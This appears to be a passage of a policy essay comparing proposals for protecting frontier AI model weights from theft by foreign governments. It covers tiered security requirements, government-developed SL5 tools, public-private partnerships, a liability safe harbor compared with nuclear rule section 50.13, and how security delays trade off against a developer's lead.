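Arnold comes close to demanding that companies be secure against states before they build certain models. His plan would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of intermediate models would have to undergo safety evaluations and keep their weights and methods secret. High-risk models would need something close to military security, with government-audited data centers and staff who have federal clearances. The government would classify these models and the methods for building them as state secrets.

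The thresholds would depend on a model's abilities, such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. Arnold wants a White House task force of company executives, independent scientists and security officials to set them. This is the weakest part of the plan, because the companies would help decide which of their own models needed expensive protection. But the tiers keep the burden on the models whose theft would matter most. Arnold also describes the security spending as a "strategic co-investment" by the government, so the companies would not pay for all of it.

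In an IFP proposal, Sella Nevo and colleagues call for the government to develop the tools for Security Level 5 (SL5). The proposal leaves open who must use them. Officials could later require companies to adopt the tools, pay them to do so or let them choose. IFP argues that the proposal would not in itself slow AI progress.

That makes the proposal easier to accept, but it postpones the hardest decision. IFP also warns of a race to the bottom, in which a company that spends heavily on security falls behind competitors that don't. Better tools would make security cheaper, but companies would still be tempted to spend too little on it, so the government would probably have to require the tools for the most dangerous models.

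Zelikow and colleagues, who include Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, also favor a partnership. They note that adversaries can easily find and target data centers, and they expect companies to "look to governments to actively defend them". They would rather let private companies prosper than nationalize them or use "blunt coercion". In return for special support, companies would accept limits on using it to gain an unfair advantage over competitors. The plan would also include allied governments, which matters because some data centers and many researchers are outside the United States.

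They suggest that government standards could create a "safe harbor", which would give companies that followed them some protection from lawsuits. Applied to theft by a foreign government, a safe harbor would be an excuse available only to developers that met the standards. Section 50.13, by contrast, excuses nuclear applicants whether or not they have taken any other precaution. A conditional excuse would give developers a reason to improve their security while sparing them from liability for an attack that no company could have stopped. It would work only if the government kept the standards demanding, since weak standards would protect careless companies too.

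Ji and Lohn worry about the opposite error, in which companies take over the government's work. They write about the cyber defense of the whole country rather than the protection of model weights. They note that AI companies have begun to fill a gap left by federal cuts, with programs such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which look for flaws in important software. They welcome the help, but argue that companies "can't replace the government's role" because a company's incentive is to limit its own liability and bad publicity, which is not the same as protecting the public.

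Their argument also applies to the weights. A developer may collect detailed information about attacks on itself, but it can't see what a foreign intelligence service is doing to its competitors, and it can't arrest or retaliate against anyone. Only a government can do those things. Ji and Lohn still hold AI companies partly responsible for cyber defense, so they give little support to an excuse like section 50.13.

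According to Arnold, AI companies, their lobbyists and politicians who favor light regulation argue that companies already want to protect their inventions, and that heavy regulation would slow them down and help China. Representative Jay Obernolte, who introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, supported federal rules but wanted them to work "without undermining American innovation", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. The Cairo Review adds that more government control over American models could make freely available Chinese ones more attractive to customers.

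Strict security does slow research, because researchers will make less progress if they need approval to move files or can't discuss their work with colleagues. But a company's interest in protecting its inventions doesn't extend to all the harm a theft could do to others, and weak security can help a rival more directly than slow research does. Suppose a developer is a year ahead of its closest foreign competitor and strict security would delay it by four months. It would still be eight months ahead. If the competitor's government stole the weights instead, the developer could lose most of its lead in a day.

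But if the competitor is only two months behind, the same delay would put the developer in second place, and it would then be guarding a model that its rival could soon match without stealing anything. Strict security is easiest to justify when a developer has a clear lead and a model that could do great harm, and hardest when several countries can already build something similar. Even then, a developer may need to keep the model away from terrorists and criminals who couldn't build one themselves.
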